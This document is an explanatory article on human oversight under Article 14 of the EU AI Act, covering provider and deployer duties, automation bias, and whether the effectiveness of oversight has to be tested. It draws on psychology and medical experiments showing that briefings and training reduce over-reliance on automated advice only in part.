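# Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and whether it can be tested

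## What does Article 14 require, and of whom?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires transparency about certain others, and leaves the rest mostly unregulated.

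Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and so that they stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. Neighbouring articles, such as those on data quality and accuracy, mainly concern the system itself, but effective oversight also depends on how the person overseeing the system behaves, usually in an organisation that the supplier does not run.

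### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a staff research note updated in October 2026, describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is based on product safety. Annex I to the Act lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, and an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of these laws and needs an outside assessment. The second is based on how the system is used. Annex III lists sensitive fields, including education, employment, migration and policing, and the uses within each that count as high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), a legal analysis of the oversight clause, reports a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

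Suppose a software company develops a program that ranks job applicants and sells it under its own name to a supermarket chain. For each vacancy, a recruiter at the chain sees the applicants in order of score and decides whom to interview. The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of its online help desk for the Act, lists job matching and ranking tools among the high-risk uses. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk class if their providers judge that they pose no significant risk of harm, but the Commission rules this out for a system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement, such as the recruiter's final decision, does not affect classification, and oversight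 is a requirement that a high-risk system must meet.

The Act divides the duties mainly between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Here the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. The recruiter is the overseer, the natural person to whom the deployer assigns oversight. If the chain wrote its own ranking program and used it in its own offices, it would be both provider and deployer.

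### How a provider shows that it complies

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, it must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a hiring system does this assessment itself, without an outside body, through a procedure called internal control. The same applies to the other systems in Annex III except biometric ones, whose providers may rely on internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant European standards or, where available, the Commission's specifications. For products under Annex I, the assessment follows the procedure in the product's own law.

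The Act states its requirements in general words such as "appropriate" and "effectively", and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Following these standards is voluntary. But once the Commission has cited one in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a system that conforms to it enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden is then on public authorities to disprove conformity. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Once cited, it will settle much of what Article 14 means for a company that assesses itself, because few providers will want to do more than the standard requires.

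### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the consolidated wording of 27 July 2026. The EU amended large parts of the Act that month but did not change Article 14's 2024 wording.

Under the basic duty in paragraph 1, providers must design and develop high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that natural persons can effectively oversee the systems while they are in use. The product must therefore allow for this oversight when it leaves the provider. For example, the software company cannot sell a program that prints only a list of names and leave the supermarket to work out how anyone might question the list.

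Paragraph 2 says human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers both the use the provider intended and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses outside that purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. If the company sells its program for sorting applications to warehouse jobs, it should expect some customer to use it for management jobs. The paragraph mentions in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

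Human oversight is meant partly to protect fundamental rights, so the overseer has to do more than spot inaccurate scores. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider counts a result as fair only if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate of 30% is 75% of the men's 40%, so the result fails the provider's test. The overseer may still conclude that the selection was fair. In Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, the provider's threshold does not bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law instead, and courts applying that law have relied more on context than on statistics.

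Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might show which parts of an application raised or lowered its score, or block a rejection until someone has opened the application. A measure for the deployer might be to have a second recruiter read a sample of the low-ranked applications each week. In both cases, the provider must identify the measures before the system reaches the market.

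Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseer must be enabled to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first, in point (a), is to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance. The recruiter would need to know, for example, that the program handles foreign diplomas badly, and would need to see enough of its results over time to notice that applicants from one town have stopped appearing near the top.

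Point (b) is awareness of automation bias, the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. This point applies in particular to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as the ranking program does.

Point (c) covers correct interpretation of the output. A score of 80 could mean that the applicant did better than 80% of the others, that the program estimates an 80% chance of a successful hire, or that the application contained most of the keywords in the job advertisement. A recruiter who does not know which meaning applies cannot judge whether a five-point gap between two applicants matters.

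Points (d) and (e) concern power over the system. Under (d), the overseer must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, as when the recruiter interviews the applicant in 140th place. Under (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. If the program sends out rejections overnight, stopping it safely would mean holding the letters and keeping the applications in the queue for a person to read.

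All five points describe what the provider must make possible. None specifies what share of wrong outputs the overseer must catch, but the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 applies to the whole list, and Article 9 separately requires the provider to test its system. Paragraph 5, on remote biometric identification, requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some policing and border uses.

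### Automation bias and its place in the law

Automation bias is much older than current AI. Psychologists, who documented it in aviation and other settings, divide the mistakes it causes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a recruiter rejects a strong applicant because the program placed her near the bottom. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, the program misreads a scanned document and drops ten years of experience from an application, and the recruiter never checks because nothing on the screen flags the mistake. Someone can commit an omission error without disagreeing with the system or even thinking about the case, so how often overseers override its recommendations is a poor measure of what they failed to notice.

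The clause on automation bias was already in the Commission's draft of 21 April 2021. Laux and Ruschemeier searched the legislative history for the reason for it and found little. The fullest explanation they quote comes from an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and referred to experiments on the matter. The recitals of the final Act (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) no longer contain that passage.

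To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, although EU law on risk often borrows scientific terms and lawmakers have long drawn on psychology when designing court procedures and rules of evidence. They find it even odder that the Act names only automation bias. Overseers may also suffer from confirmation bias, which is favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs, or algorithm aversion, which is distrusting an algorithm even where it is more accurate than a person. They call the selection somewhat arbitrary but offer a possible rationale, that the legislator may have preferred to tolerate human error as long as the power to decide does not shift to the machine.

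The selection could affect how providers design their systems. A provider that reads the clause literally has a reason to make overseers doubt the system's recommendations, for instance by surrounding each one with warnings. It has less reason to worry about wrongful overrides, in which an overseer rejects a correct output, because these harm others rather than the provider. The supermarket loses a good employee, and an applicant whom the program had rightly placed near the top loses an interview.

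### The deployer's duty and the division of control

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Under paragraph 2, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. The Act does not define these words, but the hiring example helps show what they mean. The recruiter should understand the jobs being filled and have learned how this particular program works and fails. She should be able to interview a low-ranked applicant without first having to persuade her manager. She also needs enough time to read each application and someone to call when the results look strange.

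Article 26(2) imposes a firmer duty than the Act's general provision on AI literacy, which covers staff who work with any AI system. The EU softened that provision in July 2026, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26(2) did not change, and a supermarket that assigns an incompetent person to oversee its hiring program still breaches it.

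Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor how the system operates. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system.

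The two sets of duties do not match the causes of poor oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier compared the duties with the psychological literature, which traces automation bias to features of the system and to the overseer's state of mind, workload and surroundings. The table groups the main factors they discuss by the party with the most influence over each, with illustrations from the supermarket example.

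| Factor behind automation bias | Party with most control | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| How the interface presents information | Provider | The score appears before the recruiter has seen the application |
| What the instructions explain about the system and about over-reliance | Provider | The manual mentions the weakness with foreign diplomas, or omits it |
| Training | Deployer, partly with the provider's material | A half-day course, or a link to the manual |
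| Workload and complexity of the task | Deployer | Forty applications a day, or four hundred |
| Accountability for outcomes | Deployer | Whether anyone ever asks the recruiter to justify a rejection |
| Tiredness and conscientiousness of the overseer | Deployer, in part, through rosters and selection | Who does the screening, and at what hour |

Most of the rows belong to the deployer, but the only explicit duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this to the Act's origin in product safety law, which regulates whoever makes the product. They argue that the competence, training and support that are "necessary" under Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness of automation bias as far as they control its causes. They present this as a possible and plausible reading, and it gives the word "necessary"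 something to refer to. However, Article 26 never mentions automation bias, which counts against this reading.

The provider has one way to influence how the deployer organises its work. Under Article 14(3), it can identify measures for the deployer to implement, such as a limit on applications per hour, and include them in the instructions that the deployer must follow. But Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when implementing these measures, and it is not obvious how strict a provider's staffing limits can be before they conflict with that freedom. The provider also has a commercial reason to keep the limits undemanding, since a ranking program that needs a large team of readers is harder to sell.

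### Dates and fines

None of these duties applies yet. The rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Its recitals attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

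If the software company lawfully sells the first copy of its ranking program before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, such as a state employment service, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

The European Union's amending regulation also narrowed the reach of Article 14 for some products. It moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the article does not apply directly, and required the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules. For other products under Annex I, the Commission may limit the application of individual requirements, including Article 14, where the law covering the product already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those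 cases.

Article 99, reproduced as amended in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets the penalties. It does not list Article 14 among the provisions that carry fines, but a provider that breaches Article 14 is liable through Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their systems meet the high-risk requirements. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, is on the list. For both parties, the maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a software company with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000. Each member state decides whether and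 how far its public bodies can be fined.

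## Does the Act require proof that oversight works?

The AI Act does not expressly require providers to measure how often overseers catch wrong outputs. That duty may still follow from the word "effectively" in Article 14 and the testing rules in Article 9, but both texts are open to interpretation. No court has had to decide the question, because the duties in these articles do not apply yet.

On a narrow reading, the provider only has to put overseers in a position to do their job. The software company in the hiring example could comply with the clause on automation bias by adding a page about the bias to the manual and a reminder above the ranking for recruiters to use their own judgement. An assessor would need only a checklist test to verify this, which checks whether measures such as training, warnings or a stop button exist. On a demanding reading, the measures must also work, so a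 warning that recruiters ignore does not count. Verifying that takes a performance test, which measures how well overseers detect and correct wrong outputs.

### "Effectively" and "enabled"

Laux and Ruschemeier defend the demanding reading. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause on automation bias as a simple duty to notify. A provider's best excuse would be that it is not responsible for whether any recruiter is actually aware of the bias, because the clause only requires that overseers be "enabled" to remain aware of it and the deployer controls much of what causes it. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because Article 14 explicitly requires effective oversight, which in their view makes effectiveness the standard for legal assessment. They argue that this requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether a warning made recruiters more aware.

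Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the purpose of making overseers aware of automation bias is to reduce it, so its occurrence can be evidence that the provider or the deployer failed in its duty. If experiments show that awareness alone is not enough, Article 14 would oblige both parties to adopt proportionate measures that research supports. Laux and Ruschemeier take examples from efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in courts, especially in the United States. These include reminders built into the work interface, a slower pace, simpler tasks, and records that reveal a pattern over many decisions.

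The wording of Article 14 also supplies arguments against them. Paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed so that people "can" oversee them effectively, which a system could satisfy even if some people oversee it badly. Paragraph 4 opens with the words "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so one can read its five points as the definition of effective oversight. Those points require only that overseers be enabled to do what they list, "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 5, by contrast, requires measures that "ensure" the two-person check on biometric matches, so the legislator evidently knew how to demand a result and did so only there. The explanatory text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* also begins with systems whose functioning people can oversee, and omits "effectively".

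These arguments show that a provider is not responsible for every lapse by every overseer, but not that a warning is enough, because a system can still lack the capability that paragraph 1 requires. Suppose the hiring program drops ten years of experience from an application, and nineteen out of twenty competent, trained and unhurried recruiters fail to notice because the interface hides the original document. People would not ordinarily say that such a system can be overseen effectively, whatever warnings its manual contains. Someone has to test a system with people to find out whether it has this fault. On this reading, Article 14 requires evidence about how typical overseers perform in the expected conditions of use, and the deployer is responsible for an individual recruiter's occasional lapses.

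High accuracy cannot fully replace human oversight, because Article 14(2) aims oversight particularly at the risks that remain after the provider has met requirements such as accuracy. A provider might still argue that "proportionate" allows it to skip evidence that oversight works if its system is very accurate. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace this idea to the expert group that advised the Commission before it drafted the Act. The group treated oversight as one safeguard among several, so that intensive testing of a system could make up for weak human supervision. But they add that the rules cover only high-risk systems, which leaves limited room for lenient measures.

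The 2026 amendments modestly support the demanding reading. The amending regulation softens the duty on AI literacy and attaches an express disclaimer about individual results, which Article 14 does not have. But the legislator did not amend Article 14, so the lack of a disclaimer there may mean very little.

### Does the duty to test extend to people?

Article 9, on risk management, is a firmer basis for a testing duty than the word "effectively". In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, paragraph 6 requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems comply with "the requirements set out in this Section". That section covers Articles 8 to 15, including the article on human oversight. Paragraph 8 requires the provider to test the system before it reaches the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand and that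 suit the system's intended purpose.

To run a test that fits this description, the software company could give a group of recruiters 200 applications with the program's rankings, including 20 seeded errors. Seeded errors are wrong outputs with known right answers, deliberately placed among the other cases. The metric would be the share of these errors that the recruiters catch, and the company would decide before the test what share is enough.

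But Article 9 may not require this. It requires tests of the system, and a provider could satisfy that wording with purely technical trials. It could press the stop button 1,000 times and count how often the program halts within two seconds, or check that every override a recruiter enters reaches the database. These tests have metrics and thresholds and concern Article 14, but they don't measure anyone's judgement. Paragraph 3 also limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information, so it doesn't cover understaffing at a supermarket.

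Other parts of Article 9 do cover human factors. Paragraph 5 requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use. Paragraph 7 allows testing in real-world conditions. Paragraph 3 does not exclude errors caused by a badly arranged screen, because the interface is part of the design. A test can also hold the workload at whatever level the provider's instructions recommend.

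The best argument for testing people comes from the rule on residual risk, the risk left over after the provider has taken its measures. Article 9(5) requires this risk to be judged acceptable. Suppose the program wrongly places 50 out of every 1,000 qualified applicants at the bottom of the list. If recruiters correct 40 of these errors, 10 people lose a fair chance of an interview, but if they correct only 5, 45 people do. A provider that calls the remaining risk acceptable because a human reviews the list is assuming that recruiters correct some share of the errors, and without a test it can only guess what that share is. This argument works even on the narrow reading of Article 14, since it depends only on the provider's own reliance on human review. However, Article 9 sets no minimum score, so a provider could choose an undemanding threshold and defend it as appropriate to the system's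 purpose.

Few scholars or officials have taken a clear position on whether the Act requires proof that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* treats compliance with Article 14 as something to test.

That paper, from 2025, considers human oversight alongside the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and data governance, but those requirements concern the system far more than the person using it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement empirically for automation bias. They expect EU legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to require such costly tests for every high-risk system. They instead propose a checklist of causes of automation bias and remedies for it that psychologists have verified. They also want harmonised standards to refer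 to the current state of research, so that providers would have to keep up with it. Even the main defenders of effectiveness as a legal standard therefore do not claim that every provider must run a performance test.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has come closer to recommending one. Its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), non-binding guidance that grew out of a Spanish pilot scheme for companies, proposes that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems. In a test environment with realistic cases, this mode deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer analyses how its future overseers respond. In one of the guide's examples, the software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the output as wrong and enter the correct dose. AESIA would keep the mode out of live use, where it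 could lead to a real error.

The guide does not settle what the law requires of providers. It presents the forced error mode as something a system "may include", sets no pass mark, and links it to the clause on automation bias instead of the testing duty in Article 9. It also leaves the test to the deployer, although Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before selling it. AESIA suggests keeping documents such as manuals that describe the mode, but it does not suggest keeping the results of using it.

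Technical assessors may well accept less than proof that oversight works. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks and sorts them into controls, which concern processes and safeguards, and tests, which evaluate a system empirically. It classes all seven of its checks on human oversight as controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time and that the logs are tamper-evident. Even the check on whether operators are able to supervise the system and intervene is classed as a control, though it is hard to carry out without watching operators at work. For technical robustness, five of the seven checks are tests. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as prescriptive or exhaustive, so it is not a legal opinion that Article 14 rules out performance tests.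 But an assessor who relied on the list alone could approve a system without measuring how well anyone oversees it.

The European Commission has not yet said whether the Act requires proof that oversight works. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), it promises later guidelines on the requirements themselves. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

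### The technical file and its readers

A provider must document how its system meets the requirements, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of this technical file. Three entries concern oversight. Point 2(e) calls for an assessment of the oversight measures "needed in accordance with Article 14", including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. Point 3 calls for detailed information about the system's monitoring and control, including these measures. Neither of these two entries mentions evidence that the measures work.

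Point 2(g) goes further and covers the provider's testing procedures and the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and "compliance with other relevant requirements" of the section, along with test logs and signed, dated reports. If the software company tested its program on recruiters, the results belong in this part of the file. If it did not, it could argue that oversight is not one of the "relevant" requirements for which it needed a metric. That argument is hard to reconcile with Article 9(6), which extends testing to the whole section, but a file without data on overseers would not look obviously incomplete.

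Providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves, so nobody outside the company has to read the file before the system goes on sale. When a biometric system needs an outside assessor, the assessor follows the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page and examines the provider's technical documentation and its quality management system, which covers design, development and testing. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment. Under Article 43 as adopted in 2024, the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, and must consider how well self-assessment has worked when it does so.

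The Act requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies the system. A supermarket that halves the recruitment team overseeing the system has not modified it, so oversight can deteriorate badly without anyone having to do a new assessment.

Some systems are exempt even from self-assessment of their oversight. One exemption in Article 6(3) covers certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". An example might be a program that flags inconsistencies in a recruiter's past decisions. Article 14 no longer applies once the provider decides that the system is exempt. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may lead the recruiter to change a sound decision because it was flagged, and that the Act sets no standard for what the reviewer must do or how anyone could verify it. They suggest that providers should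 have to consider the clause on automation bias before claiming the exemption.

### Proving automation bias after a failure

If a rejected applicant complains and an authority suspects that the recruiter had stopped checking the program's rankings, one decision will rarely prove it. She may have read the application and reached the same wrong conclusion on her own, and the record would look identical. Automation bias appears as a pattern over many decisions, and psychologists usually study it in experiments, for instance by comparing how people decide similar cases with and without the system's advice. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that re-enacting a company's oversight process in this way would probably take too much time and money for a legal case.

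A standardised test of individuals would be cheaper, but none is ready to be used in court. The nearest model Laux and Ruschemeier discuss is the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to assess unconscious bias. Researchers still dispute how well it predicts behaviour, and it measures associations, whereas automation bias is mainly a failure of attention.

Proving that the recruiter lacked awareness is no easier. Courts regularly establish states of mind, such as intent, but they would learn little from establishing awareness here. A recruiter who can recite the training slides may still follow the ranking blindly, while a colleague who has never heard of automation bias may check every application. Even clear proof of bias would not settle who was at fault. The software company could blame the supermarket for assigning four hundred applications a day, and the supermarket could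 blame an interface that shows the score before the application. Laux and Ruschemeier find it unclear how to separate a breach of the provider's duty from a breach of the deployer's.

They therefore consider expert testimony the only viable kind of proof for now. A behavioural psychologist could examine what the overseers learned about automation bias, the conditions they worked in, and the time stamps on their decisions. If the log shows that the recruiter confirmed 300 rejections in an hour, she spent an average of twelve seconds on each, which is too little time to read an application. Less extreme figures would be weaker evidence, since a quick decision may be an easy one. The deployer also has to keep its logs for only six months, so they may be gone by the time someone brings a claim. At best, this evidence shows that the conditions made bias likely, not that bias caused a particular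 rejection.

The choice of expert could matter too. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Court of Justice is reluctant to investigate facts and relies heavily on what the parties submit. Where the science was uncertain, it has considered the experts' credentials and fields, and whether they worked for public or private institutions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect findings from independent researchers to carry more weight, which would put a provider's own study at some disadvantage. But a provider that had tested its system with seeded errors before release would have data on its overseers' performance, which most of its opponents would lack.

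Actual reliance already matters under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its SCHUFA judgment on a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice asked whether the lender's decision depended decisively on the automated score, even if an employee could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still make an automated decision under the GDPR. A supermarket whose recruiters almost always follow the ranking runs this risk, even if it has trained them well.

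### When the right answer is disputed

Deciding that an overseer wrongly accepted an output requires knowing the ground truth, the independently established right answer. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, the selection rates are 0.30 for women and 0.40 for men, which fails the provider's 80% rule. Inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so whether they pass the rule depends on a single application.

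Suppose the recruiter approves the list. Under the provider's rule, she has let an unfair result through, and an expert might suspect automation bias, but she may have been right under EU non-discrimination law. If she rejects the list, whether she caught an error or wrongly overrode the system also depends on which standard applies. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the provider, deployer, legislature and courts may each apply a different standard of fairness, which makes it very hard to establish that automation bias distorted her judgement. The problem is worse for AI systems that assist courts, because only another legal procedure can determine whether a judicial decision was correct.

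Many errors are not disputed in this way. A tester can establish in advance that a decade of work experience is missing or that an insulin dose is dangerous, then count how often overseers notice. When fairness is contested, a tester could still record whether the recruiter noticed the gap between the two rates and looked into its cause, without scoring her final decision as right or wrong.

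## Does making people aware of automation bias reduce it?

Article 14(4)(b) assumes that overseers who know about automation bias will rely less on wrong outputs. Experiments only partly support this. In the most direct test, a briefing about the bias cut commission errors by about a third but did not reduce omission errors. More recently, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when a chatbot gave them bad advice.

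### Why people over-rely on automated advice

Psychologists explain automation bias mainly as misplaced attention. Checking a system that is usually right takes effort and rarely finds an error, so people with other work to do check less. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention, that this is true of both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not fix it. They concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

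In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka measured how much attention people withdraw when they have an automated aid. Eighty students flew simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when a gauge or the map required a response, but it failed to announce six of the 100 such events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six events on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others.

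The aid also issued six wrong directives, which the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that these instruments were always right and that the aid was not, yet on average they followed 3.92 of the six. They also underrated the aid, estimating that its directives were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Knowing that the system made mistakes therefore did not lead them to look for the mistakes. Students who thought the aid was less accurate made fewer errors, but this may be because people who check more also discover more of the aid's mistakes.

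Responsibility seems to matter too. Students who felt they could off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map to the aid made more errors of both kinds. Making professional pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulation had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors (Mosier, Skitka and Heers, 1998). The researchers found this link only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A supermarket that writes "responsible for final decisions" into a recruiter's job description may therefore change very little. The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there, so an overseer's account of what she checked is weak evidence.

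### Briefing people about the bias

Skitka's second experiment tested the effect of awareness directly. It used the same simulation with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and another that they must check every directive. The third group was also told to check every directive, and learned that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with each directive.

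The briefing about automation bias reduced commission errors. Students who received it followed 2.59 of six wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could check and 3.31 among those told that they must. No form of training significantly changed omission errors, with participants missing 1.85 of six unannounced events on average. The "Verify" prompt and the presence of a partner had no significant effect on either kind of error. Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal version of the experiment, also reports that the briefing reduced only commission errors.

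The split is probably because a wrong directive gives people an occasion to remember the briefing and check the gauge before they press a button. Without a directive, they have to watch the gauges constantly to catch a problem, which is the effort the aid was supposed to save them.

Parasuraman and Manzey's verdict is correct if "prevented" means eliminated, but the briefing did achieve a reduction of a third. That is probably close to the best a briefing can do. The briefed students still followed 43% of the wrong directives, although the contrary evidence was on the same screen and took only a glance to check. A recruiter has to open and read an application to check a score. The students also began the test minutes after the briefing, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect would last through months of routine work.

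### Practising with failures

A trainer can let people see a system fail instead of only telling them that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared the two approaches with 23 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults.

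In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to respond in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures in training. Experiencing this one failure brought the first group's figure down to 22% when the aid missed another fault later, while the second group's was again 18%. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but the gap on the first missed fault is too large to be due to chance.

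The training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. On the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm correctly but gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training did no better than the rest. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which false diagnoses during training led people to check later diagnoses more thoroughly but not to monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

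Spain's supervisory agency recommends a "forced error" mode, but its insulin pump example gives practice only against commission errors. A doctor who trained only on such cases might be no better at noticing that the pump had failed to raise an alarm. To cover omission errors, the mode would also have to leave out some needed warnings.

Students who caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings when diagnosing earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. But about a fifth of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. A log showing that a recruiter opened an application therefore does not prove that she considered its contents.

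### Doctors with AI advice

Most of the recent evidence comes from medicine, because researchers there can often establish the right diagnosis in advance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, singles out a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

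| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures do not transfer directly to hospitals, because the AI product was fictitious and a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably not stay in use for long. Real systems fail less often, which gives doctors less reason to check and makes each failure more surprising.

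Older medical systems misled doctors too, though less often. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors, not the rate at which the clinicians accepted wrong advice, and it can be high even when AI reduces errors overall. If clinicians made 100 errors without AI and 44 with it, 20 of them because they followed wrong advice, automation bias would account for 45% of the remaining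 errors, although the total had fallen by more than half. Bauer takes the result as an example of Article 14(4)(b) failing to prevent the bias it anticipates, but the figure alone does not show whether better awareness would have helped.

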